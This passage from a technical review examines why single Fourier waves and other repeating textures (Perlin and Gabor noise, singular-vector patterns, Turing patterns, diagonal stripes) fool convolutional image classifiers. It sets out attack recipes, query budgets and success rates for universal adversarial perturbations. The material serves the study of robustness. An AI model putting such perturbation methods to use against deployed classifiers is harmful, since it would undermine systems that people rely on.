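These penalties favour sparse spectra, in which few frequencies are active. If a β spread evenly over 16 conjugate pairs of waves has the same ℓ2 size as one that uses a single pair, its penalty is four times as large in a two-layer convolutional network and eight times as large in a four-layer one. Depth therefore strengthens the preference for sparse spectra in convolutional networks, but it makes no difference in fully connected ones.

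The surviving frequencies must separate the training classes, so they depend on the data, and the theorem alone doesn't determine them. If separating the classes requires many frequencies, β will contain many.

### From a sparse spectrum to one harmful wave

The effect of a single wave can be derived from the work of Gunasekar and colleagues, although they did not study attacks. Because the model is linear, a perturbation v changes the score by β · v on every input. Among all perturbations of ℓ2 size r, the one with the same shape as β has the largest effect, r · ‖β‖, where ‖β‖ is the ℓ2 size of β.

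A real-valued wave of size r has two conjugate coefficients, each of magnitude r/√2. If its stripes line up with those in β, it changes the score by √2 · r · |β̂(k)|. If β has no component at the wave's frequency, the wave doesn't change the score.

Now suppose that β uses s conjugate pairs. The strongest pair must hold at least 1/s of the squared size of β, so the best single wave has at least 1/√s of the effect of the best possible pattern:

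| Active pairs in β | Effect of the best wave, relative to the best pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | At least 50% |
| 16 | At least 25% |
| 510 (every pair on a 32 × 32 grid) | At least 4.4% |

Random noise of the same size typically achieves about 3% on a 32 × 32 greyscale image. A network with a sparse spectrum is therefore far more sensitive to a few waves than to noise, but the guarantee almost disappears when the spectrum is full.

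With two classes, the wave pushes every score the same way, so it can only change the labels of images in one class. A strong enough wave causes every image to be labeled as the other class, just as the best waves on CIFAR-10 approached the 90% limit for ten classes.

In this model, the position of the stripes also matters, because shifting the best wave by a quarter of a cycle removes its effect. The single Fourier attack partly avoids this problem because its patterns for (i, j) and (N − i, N − j) are a quarter of a cycle apart. At least one of them therefore has 71% or more of the effect of a perfectly aligned wave, though perhaps in the opposite direction.

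Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, use the same theorem to prove what sounds like the opposite, that gradient descent makes a two-layer linear convolutional network as robust as possible to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients all stay below a limit ε. The worst such perturbation changes the score by ε · Σₖ |β̂(k)|, and training keeps this sum small.

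The two results are compatible because they assume different limits on the attacker. Faghri and colleagues limit the strength of each wave, while an ℓ2 limit restricts only the total strength, so the attacker can put all of it into one frequency. Changing a single pixel spreads the strength evenly over the spectrum, so each Fourier coefficient is small. The bias that protects the network against such changes can leave it exposed to a concentrated wave.

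### The assumptions behind the theorem

Gunasekar and colleagues assume a linear network with one output, filters as wide as the image, wrap-around edges, and training data that a linear rule can separate. They also assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. With more than two layers, they prove only that training approaches a stationary point of the penalty, which need not be its minimum.

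Practical image classifiers violate most of these conditions. Gunasekar and colleagues expect nonlinear networks with pooling to have a related but different bias, and theory has progressed slowly since. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) fully describes the bias only for ReLU models with one or two neurons, a squared loss and high-dimensional data, so its results don't cover deep convolutional networks.

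The assumption of full-width filters is especially important, because practical filters are often only three pixels wide.

### How small filters change the bias

*Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) derives the weight-norm penalty on β for two-layer networks with filters of any width K on D pixels. At full width, the penalty is the sum of the Fourier magnitudes, as before. For colour images, it groups the three channels at each frequency, so training tends to drop whole frequencies rather than single colours. At width 1, the penalty is 2√D · ‖β‖, which does not favour sparse spectra.

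Other widths fall between these extremes. The cost always lies between 2√(D/K) · ‖β‖ and 2√D · ‖β‖, so for a filter of width 3, the shape of the spectrum can change the cost by at most a factor of √3, about 1.7. For a full-width filter on a row of 1,024 pixels, the factor can reach 32. The argument that a sparse spectrum leads to a single harmful wave is therefore much weaker for two-layer networks with small filters.

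Small filters do have a preference of their own. At width 2, the cost is

2√D · √( Σₖ |β̂(k)|² / (1 + α cos(2πk/D)) ),

with α set to whichever value between −1 and 1 makes it smallest. A positive α makes low frequencies cheap and high ones expensive, and a negative α does the opposite. Neighbouring frequencies always cost nearly the same. The network is thus drawn towards one end of the spectrum instead of a few isolated waves, which fits the bright patches in the heat maps better than extreme sparsity would.

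Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of filter width on CIFAR-10 in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks with full-width or small filters, and locally connected networks, which have small filters with separate weights at every position. In the convolutional networks with small filters, the learned patterns and adversarial perturbations had more energy at high frequencies, and depth increased this effect. Locally connected networks did not show the effect to the same extent, so convolution's shared weights are part of the cause.

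Their measurements also agree with the prediction that small filters lose the preference for sparsity. The sum of the Fourier magnitudes divided by their ℓ2 norm roughly measures how spread out a spectrum is. For linear networks with one hidden layer, the ratio calculated from the averages is about 2.9 with full-width filters, 4.1 with full connections and 5.2 with small filters. Only the full-width filters produced a sparser spectrum than the fully connected network.

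In another experiment, they hid a faint signal in every training and test image. Each class had its own random pattern, confined to a low, medium or high band of frequencies. A network that learned the patterns could classify almost perfectly, while linear networks without the signal got about 40% right. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers:

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
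|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

The signal had a different strength in each band, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In the medium and high columns, every network had access to the same useful information, but only the one with small shared filters made much use of it. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that training data alone can't explain which frequencies a network learns.

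Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the shift to high frequencies by the uncertainty principle, under which a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies. This explains why the spectrum spreads out, but not why it favours high frequencies. A three-pixel averaging filter, for example, passes low frequencies best. The preference must depend partly on which frequencies help classify the training images, and the difference between architectures disappeared on MNIST, where fine detail is of little use. On ImageNet, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the smallest margins at low frequencies in a ResNet-50, even though most of its filters are small.

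Attacks on other architectures suggest that network design also has an effect. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations for vision transformers had more low-frequency energy than those for a ResNet-18. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly reports that adversarial examples fool convolutional networks through their middle and high frequencies, and transformers through their low and middle ones.

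### Convolution supplies the basis and training chooses within it

The structural and data-based explanations can both be right because they account for different things. Convolution keeps the frequencies separate in a linear stack with stride 1, and training determines how strongly the network responds to each. Filter size and depth also affect those responses, so the architecture has some influence on which waves fool the network.

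If the combined account is right, new training data or a new training method should move a convolutional network's sensitivity from some waves to others, as it did in the experiments with noise, SVHN and exchanged frequencies. A network without convolution should be sensitive to whatever directions are useful, whether or not they are waves. In an experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the boundary of a fully connected network did follow a randomly rotated direction.

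Photographs complicate the second prediction because waves describe them well. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose cosine waves partly because they approximate the patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across natural images. A network without convolution might therefore learn to use waves because it learned from photographs. Wang and colleagues' finding that transformers also rely on small sets of frequencies is consistent with this. Tsuzuku and Sato's fully connected network, however, mostly lacked bright patches even though it also learned from images, which suggests that photographs alone are not enough to produce the strong sensitivity to single waves.

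## The case that waves are one of many repeating patterns that fool networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so a pattern that repeats across the image can trigger that filter at thousands of positions. Several groups have fooled networks with patterns other than sine waves, such as bands, stripes, spots and labyrinths. On this view, networks are sensitive to dense, low-level textures in general, and waves are just the easiest ones to write down.

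### Noise borrowed from computer graphics

Film and game artists use procedural noise, texture that a short formula generates from a few numbers. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, by Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, tests two kinds as universal perturbations.

Perlin noise starts from a coarse grid laid over the image. Two parameters set the grid's horizontal and vertical spacing.

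1. Give each grid point a random direction.
2. For each pixel, take the four surrounding grid points and measure how far the pixel lies from each one along that point's direction.
3. Blend the four numbers smoothly into one value.
4. Add up to four such layers, each with a grid twice as fine as the last. Call the total S.
5. Replace S with sin(2πφS).

The last step turns the smooth variation in S into bands, and φ sets how closely they are packed. If S rose at a steady rate across the image, the result would be a plain wave. But S rises and falls irregularly, so the bands bend and vary in width, like contour lines on a map.

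Gabor noise is closer to a wave. Its building block, the Gabor kernel, is

exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)].

The cosine is a wave with wavelength λ and direction ω. The exponential fades the wave out away from the centre. The noise is the sum of copies of the kernel placed at random points. A fourth parameter sets the number of stripe directions, from 1 to 12.

A pure wave occupies one conjugate pair of frequencies. Fading it out with a window spreads the spectrum, because neighbouring frequencies must cancel the wave outside the window. For example, a wavelength of 8 pixels corresponds to 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image. If the window falls to half strength 20 pixels from its centre, the spectrum falls to half strength about 2.5 cycles away from 28. Scattering the copies changes the strengths and phases within this narrow band but adds no frequencies outside it. As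 the window widens, the band shrinks towards a single point, the pure wave. Co and colleagues also adjust the contrast so that the stripes are equally strong everywhere, which adds some weaker frequencies.

They drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind, with an ℓ∞ size of 16/255, and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images. They counted every misclassified image as a success, even if the network also misclassified it without a pattern, so the error on clean images is the baseline. The table gives error rates for the Perlin pattern that worked best on Inception v3, and the share of images that the network misclassified with at least one pattern in a set.

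| Network | Clean images | One Perlin pattern | Any of 1,000 Perlin patterns | Any of 10,000 random noise patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 96.3% | 55.7% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 93.6% | 46.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 87.0% | 38.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% | 37.5% |

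Most patterns worked without tuning. On Inception v3, the median error was 57.7% for Perlin noise and 49.1% for Gabor noise, compared with 27.0% for random noise. Gabor noise caused more errors with broad stripes, while Perlin noise caused more with fine bands, except on the adversarially trained network.

For about 80% of the Perlin noise patterns, even the most common wrong label covered no more than 10% of the images. This suggests that the networks don't simply classify the texture instead of the object, although Perlin noise did often produce the labels "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain". Co and colleagues infer that the patterns disturb low-level features that many classes share. They note that filters in the early layers of trained networks often look like Gabor kernels.

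Their headline figure of fewer than ten queries per successful attack applies to attacks on individual images. For each image, Bayesian optimisation adjusted the Perlin parameters using the class probabilities from Inception v3. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly, with an average of 7 queries per success. Random parameters reached the same success rate with an average of about 36 queries. Finding a universal pattern took far more queries, up to 5,000, because each of up to 100 candidates had to be tried on 50 images. The resulting pattern caused a 71.4% error rate, barely above the 70.2% that the top 2% of random Perlin patterns reached.

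*Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, a follow-up by Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), counts changed labels, as the fool ratio does, so its results are easier to compare with the single-wave results. Random Gabor noise in one direction, with an ℓ∞ size of 12/255, had a median fool ratio of 55.5% on VGG-19, 46.8% on ResNet-50 and 34.9% on Inception v3. Random noise changed 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2% of labels on the same networks.

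### Patterns that stretch a hidden layer

Procedural noise resembles some universal perturbations that researchers had computed from the networks themselves. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the pattern that most disturbs a chosen hidden layer. For a small perturbation v, the change in the layer's output is roughly J(x)v. Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates each output of the layer to each pixel of the image x. They maximise

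Σₓ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q

over a batch of images, with the ℓ∞ size of v fixed at 10/255. The exponent q, usually 10, gives more weight to the largest changes. If both sizes were ℓ2 sizes and the batch held one image, the answer would be the leading right singular vector of J(x).

For a batch of 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the matrix would fill about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid storing it by using a version of the power method, which needs only products with the matrix:

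1. Start with any pattern v.
2. Multiply it by J(x) to get the change in the hidden layer for each image.
3. Raise each number to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
4. Multiply by the transpose of J(x) to return to pixels, and add up the results for all images.
5. Keep only the sign of each pixel value, and repeat from step 2.

The best patterns computed from 64 images changed 52% of labels on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. Patterns computed for layers near the input tended to work best. The pattern for VGG-19 changed 60% of VGG-16's labels and 47% of ResNet-50's, more than the patterns computed for those two networks did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all such networks learn to detect edges, so a pattern full of edges disturbs them. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) continues this work.

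The method applies the idea behind Tsuzuku and Sato's analysis to a real network, including its ReLUs. The patterns it finds have visible structure but are not plain waves.

### Turing patterns

In 1952 Alan Turing showed how two chemicals that react and diffuse can form spots and stripes. In *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata* (2020), Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues noticed that Khrulkov and Oseledets's perturbations look like these Turing patterns, and derived a reason for the resemblance.

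With q = 2, one round of the power method becomes

v → sign(A v), where A = Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x).

In a stack of convolutions and ReLUs, J(x) is a product of convolution matrices M and diagonal matrices D. Each D has a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off, so only the D matrices depend on the image. For the first layer, A is a sum of M₁ᵀD₁M₁ over many images. If every ReLU is on for the same share c of images, D₁ averages to c times the identity, so the average of M₁ᵀD₁M₁ is c · M₁ᵀM₁, which is a convolution.

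For deeper layers, the argument also assumes that ReLUs in different layers switch independently and that the correlation between two ReLUs in the same layer depends only on their relative position. Tursynbek and colleagues checked the assumptions on VGG-19. In the first six ReLU layers, the share of the time a unit was on varied by about 8 to 17% around the layer's mean. Corresponding units in layers five and six were in the same state 55.3% of the time, compared with 54.9% expected for independent units with the same on-rates.

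The update then becomes sign(Y ∗ v), where Y is one fixed filter and ∗ is convolution. This is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell's next value depends only on its neighbours. Filters with positive weights in the centre and negative weights around them are a known way to produce Turing patterns. The derivation also suggests that patterns aimed at deeper layers should have larger features, because more convolutions contribute to Y. The patterns for the first 15 layers of VGG-19 showed this trend.

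An attacker can therefore skip the network's weights and search for a good Y using predicted labels. Tursynbek and colleagues did this with an evolutionary algorithm, 512 training images and an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255:

| Pattern | MobileNetV2 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter, random settings | 52.8% | 52.6% | 45.3% |
| Simple filter, optimised | 56.2% | 55.4% | 47.2% |
| Every filter weight optimised, colour channels mixed | 94.8% | 77.5% | 53.1% |

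Some of the gain from optimising a pattern was specific to the network it was optimised for. The pattern that changed 94.8% of MobileNetV2's labels changed only 35.0% of Inception v3's, fewer than a random Turing pattern did.

Some of the optimised patterns looked like single waves. To test this, Tursynbek and colleagues kept only the strongest frequencies in each pattern, which in one version of the test meant those within 10% of the maximum. On VGG-19 the fool ratio stayed between 77.7% and 78.0%. On Inception v3, one pattern was equally unaffected, while the other changed visibly and its fool ratio fell by about two percentage points. They conclude that their method usually reproduces the single Fourier attack but can also find other patterns.

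### Diagonal stripes from predicted labels

Wu and colleagues built their stripes from one-pixel diagonal lines. In each round, the attack picks a random diagonal that wraps around the image and tries raising and lowering the pixels on it. It keeps whichever version changes more labels, carries over part of the earlier changes as momentum, and rescales the pattern to a fixed ℓ2 size. A run of 1,000 rounds on 500 images takes up to a million queries.

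The finished pattern fooled VGG-16 on 77.4% of the images the network had classified correctly. With the same number of images and a similar or larger ℓ2 size, the 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 57.8% and Khrulkov and Oseledets's method reached 56.4%, although both used the network's weights. When Wu and colleagues transferred the three patterns to ResNet-50, the rates were 43.1%, 28.3% and 31.0%, in the same order.

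They attribute the attack's success to its stripes, because filters in the first layer of a trained network often respond to stripes. To test this more directly, they compared diagonal updates to the pattern with evolutionary search and random sampling. They attacked a tutorial model for handwritten digits that they had deployed on Microsoft Azure. At similar ℓ2 sizes, diagonal updates fooled the model on 83.1% of images, evolutionary search on 68.4% and random sampling on 44.9%. However, restricting the pattern to diagonals also makes the search much smaller, so part of the advantage may come from easier optimisation.

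### Gabor frames instead of global waves

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, argue that windowed waves capture networks' shared sensitivities better than global Fourier waves do. They use a Gabor frame, a set of windowed waves at many positions and frequencies that has more members than the image has pixels. Such a set can describe an edge in one part of the image, whereas a global wave covers the whole image.

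Their attack takes repeated gradient steps for each image and limits the perturbation δ by δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M comes from the frame. They computed perturbations on one network and tested them on others. On standard ImageNet networks, their attack's average success rate was 74.5%, compared with 32.8% for an attack based on the Fourier transform and 33.6% for AutoAttack, which works on pixels. On networks trained to resist attacks, the rates were 63.4%, 32.1% and 30.9%, in the same order.

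Every image gets its own perturbation, so these results are evidence about the choice of basis, not about whether one fixed pattern fools a network on many images. The comparison of bases is also imperfect, because Kouni and colleagues matched the attacks by the volume of the set of allowed perturbations, and two sets of equal volume can allow perturbations of very different sizes in the directions that matter.

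Their settings also make the contrast with Fourier analysis less clear. The window is as wide as the image, and on ImageNet the frame has only two frequencies in each direction, zero and 112 cycles. The frame includes the window at every position, so shifting a perturbation barely changes its size as measured by M. A measure with this property amounts to a separate weight for each global wave, as a convolution does. The higher success rate may therefore come from how M weights different frequencies, or from the size limit, rather than from localisation.

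### Comparing patterns on equal terms

To show that a pure wave is special, an experiment would have to give it and its rivals the same trained networks, the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes, and the same tuning effort, measured in candidates tried and images used. None of these studies does so. The closest available figures are for ResNets:

| Pattern | Size | How the researchers chose it | Labels changed |
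|---|---|---|---|
| Signed wave (Tsuzuku and Sato) | 10/255 | Best average frequency for four networks | 40.1% |
| Diagonal stripes (Wu and colleagues) | ℓ2 size equal to 10/255 at every pixel | Predicted labels on 500 images | 40.9% |
| Singular vector (Khrulkov and Oseledets) | 10/255 | The network's weights and 64 images | 44% |
| Gabor noise (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu) | 12/255 | Median of 1,000 random draws | 46.8% |
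| Turing pattern (Tursynbek and colleagues) | 10/255 | Search on the target's labels | 61.4% |

Wu and colleagues count only images that the network first classified correctly, and the trained copies of the networks differ. Still, the first four patterns are within seven points of each other. The random Gabor noise is notable because nobody tuned it, although it was slightly stronger than the wave. Tsuzuku and Sato's results at 10/255 and 20/255 suggest that their wave would have changed about 45% of labels at 12/255.

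The Turing figure comes from the only direct comparison with single waves in these studies. Tursynbek and colleagues report 61.4% for Turing patterns and 40.1% for the wave on ResNet, 58.2% and 44.1% on GoogLeNet, and 81.2% and 53.3% on VGG-16. Their wave figures match those Tsuzuku and Sato published for the signed attack, which used one frequency for all the networks. A wave chosen separately for each network would probably have done better.

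The wave's frequency is two whole numbers, although the comparison lists the wave as having 150,528 parameters and the Turing pattern as having two. The Turing pattern may have had more than two adjustable numbers, because its result on VGG-16 is far above the 55.4% that the simple filter reached on VGG-19 and closer to the results with every weight optimised.

### The reply from concentrated spectra

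All these results are compatible with structural sensitivity, because many of the patterns consist mostly of a few neighbouring waves. In a linear stack with stride 1, the square of the factor by which a pattern is stretched is the average of the squared factors for its waves, weighted by each wave's share of the pattern's squared size. Small filters respond similarly to neighbouring frequencies, so a narrow band around the best wave is stretched nearly as much as that wave alone. For example, on 32 pixels, the filter (1, 0, −1) stretches the best single wave, at 8 cycles, by a factor of 2. It stretches a pattern with half its squared size at 8 cycles and a quarter each at 7 and 9 by a factor of 1.98.

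Gabor noise with one stripe direction fits this description. The diagonal stripes also have a restricted spectrum because their values are constant along each diagonal. They contain only waves of the form (k, N − k), which make up 224 of the 50,176 frequencies on ImageNet. Tsuzuku and Sato claim only that Fourier waves describe at least a subset of universal perturbations, and their result for layers with larger strides also allows combinations of several waves.

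The theory also doesn't predict that a pure wave should be the most effective perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit. It concerns how much a network stretches a perturbation relative to its ℓ2 size. A pattern that changes every pixel by the full amount has a larger ℓ2 size than a cosine with the same peak, and Turing patterns and singular vectors both have this advantage.

The Turing patterns offer more specific support. Once the ReLUs average out, A is a convolution, and its singular vectors are waves. Without the sign step, repeated multiplication by A would converge on the waves with the largest response. This also means the automaton favours concentrated spectra from the start, so the frequency-removal test shows that a few waves are enough to produce the effect, but not that an unrestricted search would end up with them.

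Perlin noise is harder to explain this way. Its bands bend and change width, which spreads its spectrum over many frequencies, yet it did more damage than Gabor noise at the same ℓ∞ size. None of these studies tested a Perlin pattern with scrambled phases. That test would help to show whether the bands themselves matter, because scrambling destroys them but keeps the strength of every wave. In a linear stack with stride 1, the scrambled pattern would disturb the final feature maps as much as the original, provided that all colour channels received the same phase changes. If it fooled real networks much less often than the original at the same ℓ2 size, the bands and edges would matter in their own right.

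## Whether the linear analysis predicts which waves do damage

If a pattern's spectrum determines how much harm it does, the linear analysis should distinguish harmful waves from harmless ones. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that waves are natural directions for a linear convolutional network. Their proof doesn't show that the network amplifies some waves much more than others or that the amplified waves change the class scores, and the attack follows only if both are true.

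### The same waves in any order

In a linear stack of convolutions with stride 1, the weights alone decide which waves have large singular values. For example, on a row of eight pixels, the filter (1, 0, −1) can be compared with (1, 0, 1), which adds each pixel's two neighbours:

| Cycles k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Response of (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |

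Both filters have the same singular vectors, but one removes the wave that the other amplifies most. An attacker who knows only that a network is convolutional can therefore list candidate waves but cannot rank them.

The filter (0, 1, 0) copies its input, so its response to every wave is 1. Its singular values are therefore all equal, and any orthogonal set of patterns, not just waves, can serve as its singular vectors. Waves are weak points only if the network responds more strongly to some of them than to others.

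### Layers with random weights

Daniely and Mehalel studied how uneven a layer is before training. Their Theorem 3.2 covers a single linear layer with wrap-around edges, d input channels and q output channels, on an image of P pixels. They draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, and divide the output by the square root of the number of filter positions. If

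d ≥ C · q and q ≥ C · log P,

then with a probability of at least 99%, all the singular values lie between two positive constants, a and b. These constants don't depend on the image size or the number of channels. Because the layer has more inputs than outputs, it also sends some channel combinations to zero at every frequency, and the theorem leaves these out.

The constants in the proof are a = 0.05, b = 30 and C = 20,000, so the largest singular value could be 600 times the smallest. On a 32 × 32 image, the layer would need at least 139,000 output channels and 2.8 billion input channels, while practical layers rarely have more than a few thousand. The theorem also requires a layer that narrows, but the first layer of an image classifier widens from three colours to dozens of channels. The upper limit needs much weaker conditions, but it alone doesn't rule out a layer that barely responds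 to some frequencies.

A simpler calculation suggests that random layers of ordinary size also stretch different frequencies by fairly similar amounts. With the same random weights, if a wave has fixed strengths in the input channels and a total ℓ2 size of 1, each output channel's response has an average squared magnitude of 1/d, whatever the frequency. The total over the q output channels averages q/d, and the random differences between channels largely cancel in the sum. With 64 output channels, the stretching typically varies by about 6 to 9% from one frequency to another. Over 50 such layers, these variations would multiply to a typical factor of about 1.6.

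A strong preference within a single layer must therefore come from training. A whole network can have one even when its filters are random, because pooling and stride treat frequencies differently. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* with artificial 32 × 32 greyscale images. Each image combined one faint wave with noise in all other directions, and the wave's sign gave the class. They trained a separate network for each frequency on 10,000 images.

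All the networks except LeNet fitted the training images almost perfectly, but they classified new images well only at some frequencies. A DenseNet succeeded at just a few, and simple logistic regression did better. The tasks differed only in frequency, so the uneven results can't come from the statistics of photographs. Removing all the pooling layers made accuracy similar across frequencies.

Average pooling can cause this because it weakens fine patterns and then merges them with broad ones. On a 32-pixel row, averaging two neighbouring pixels preserves 98% of the amplitude of a two-cycle wave but only 20% of that of a 14-cycle wave. Keeping every second result then makes the 14-cycle wave indistinguishable from the wave with index 30, which has the same broad bands as the two-cycle wave. Noise at index 30 keeps 98% of its amplitude and masks the fine signal.

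They also identified an architecture's preferred directions without training it. They gave the network many sets of random weights, computed the gradient of its output with respect to the image for each set, and found the directions in which these gradients were largest on average. For a ResNet-18, each leading direction contained a comb of separate frequencies instead of a single wave. Tsuzuku and Sato's result for layers with stride also allows such combinations.

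These preferences affect what a network learns from photographs. In one experiment, researchers marked every CIFAR-10 training image with a faint signal that revealed its class. When the signal lay along a ResNet-18's most preferred directions, the network relied on it and did very badly on normal test images, but with the signal along the least preferred directions, the network classified them almost as well as usual. The architecture therefore influences which useful frequencies a network learns, beyond the implicit bias of the convolutions.

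### Why sensitive frequencies come in patches

Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions also don't explain why waves of similar frequency tend to have similar fool ratios. They attribute this to small filters, and in their experiment, single layers with 3 × 3 filters responded similarly to such waves.

The reason is that a filter three pixels wide has few ways to vary its response. Let θ = 2πk/N be the phase change of a wave from one pixel to the next. For fixed channel strengths, the squared response along a row always has the form

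c₀ + c₁ cos θ + s₁ sin θ + c₂ cos 2θ + s₂ sin 2θ.

Five numbers describe the whole curve, so it can't have a narrow spike. By an inequality of Marcel Riesz, a width-three filter's response to a wave m cycles from its peak frequency is at least cos(2πm/N) times its peak response, for m up to N/4. The filter (1, 0, −1) falls off exactly this fast, so no filter of width three is more selective around its peak.

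For a filter of width K, the same inequality guarantees at least half of the peak response within N/(3(K − 1)) cycles:

| Filter width and image width | Range with at least half the peak response |
|---|---|
| 3 on 32 pixels | 5 cycles either side |
| 3 on 224 pixels | 37 cycles either side |
| 7 on 224 pixels | 12 cycles either side |
| 11 on 32 pixels | 1 cycle either side |

The last row also applies to a stack of five layers with 3 × 3 filters, because together they act as one filter 11 pixels wide. A deep linear network could therefore be very selective, even with small filters. The experiment used single layers, so it doesn't rule out this possibility. Broad patches in a deep network require a further condition, such as several layers that prefer similar frequencies or an early layer that largely determines the result.

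Filter size also doesn't determine where the patches lie. Tsuzuku and Sato chose a different target wave for each of their four layers, although all the filters were 3 × 3. In an actual classifier, training determines where the patches lie.

### Most waves average to zero

Global average pooling at the end of ResNet-50 and DenseNet is a more serious problem for the linear analysis. It replaces each final feature map with its mean, and a fully connected layer turns the means into class scores. In a linear network with stride 1 and wrap-around edges, a wave in the image produces the same wave in the final feature maps. Its light and dark stripes cancel in the mean, so the class scores don't change.

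Such a network would have a singular value of zero for every wave except the zero frequency, even if its first layers amplified that wave more than any other input. It would respond only to the average value of each colour channel, so it could hardly classify photographs.

Bruna and Mallat (2012) met the same obstacle in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, where they designed networks whose output doesn't change when the image shifts. Their filters remove the image's average, so the filtered image averages to zero. They point out that the average stays at zero after any further linear step whose output shifts with the image. A useful average therefore requires a nonlinear step, and they chose the absolute value.

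Stride lets a few waves change the feature map's average. Five halvings reduce a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 feature map, a total stride of 32. At that resolution, waves look identical if their frequencies differ by multiples of 7, so a wave becomes constant, and can change the average, only if both i and j are multiples of 7, as in (14, 21). There are 32 multiples of 7 from 0 to 217, so 32 × 32 = 1,024 of the 50,176 waves, or about 2%, meet this condition.

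*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) describes a DenseNet for smaller images that reduces 32 × 32 feature maps to 8 × 8. Only the 16 waves out of 1,024 whose frequencies are multiples of 8 survive in this network. Tsuzuku and Sato found patches of neighbouring frequencies in most of their heat maps, whereas the linear account of the class scores predicts isolated dots on a regular grid for these networks.

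The argument doesn't apply in the same way to the standard VGG-16, which passes its final feature maps to fully connected layers without averaging them. Those layers can give different weights to light and dark stripes, so a wave can change the scores even in a linear network. VGG-16 had the highest fool ratio of the four ImageNet networks, but it was also the most sensitive to random noise, so the lack of averaging may not explain its high fool ratio.

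### How a ReLU carries a wave to the output

A ReLU keeps the positive half of each cycle and replaces the rest with zero, so the stripes no longer cancel. For a cosine of amplitude A, the average after the ReLU is

(1/2π) · ∫ A cos θ dθ = A/π ≈ 0.32 A,

where the integral runs over the positive half, from −π/2 to π/2. The result is the same for any frequency or position of the stripes, as long as each cycle spans enough pixels. Besides this constant, the rectified wave contains the original wave at half strength and weaker waves at even multiples of its frequency.

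The eight-pixel example shows the difference. The input is a cosine of amplitude 1, followed by the filter (1, 0, −1):

| Cycles k | Amplitude after the filter | Average without ReLU | Average with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are slightly below A/π because eight points sample the wave coarsely. Later strides also preserve the constant, so the wave can now reach the output even if its frequency is not a multiple of 7.

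This calculation partly supports the linear analysis. If the image contributes nothing to the feature maps, each channel's average rises in proportion to the wave's strength in that channel. The total ℓ2 change in the averages is then proportional to how much the layer stretches the wave, so the waves that the layer stretches most also change the averages most.

On a photograph, the feature maps already contain other values. Where a value is far above zero, the ReLU stays on for the whole cycle and the stripes cancel. Where it is far below zero, the ReLU stays off and blocks the wave. Only positions where the wave switches the ReLU on and off add to the average. If the existing values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, a faint wave of amplitude A raises the average by about

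A²/(10s).

At A = s/2, the effect is 0.025s, compared with 0.16s on an empty feature map. It now grows with the square of the amplitude and is weaker in channels where photographs already produce large values. The ranking of waves therefore depends on the images as well as the singular values.

In a linear classifier, shifting a wave's stripes so that light and dark swap reverses its effect on the class scores. But with a ReLU between a single convolution and global averaging, both versions of the wave raise the averages by about the same amount. This would help to explain why one fixed wave can push very different images towards the same classes. Researchers could test the explanation by adding a wave and its negative to the same images and comparing the new labels. Yin and colleagues gave their waves random signs, but they report only error rates rather than the new labels.

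In a full network, the position of the stripes should matter somewhat more because of stride. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that global averaging makes a network completely insensitive to shifts if every layer has stride 1, even with nonlinear steps. Practical networks are much more sensitive. When they moved small photographs by one pixel on a black background, one ResNet-50 changed its prediction 29% of the time and another 20%.

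### Edges and colours

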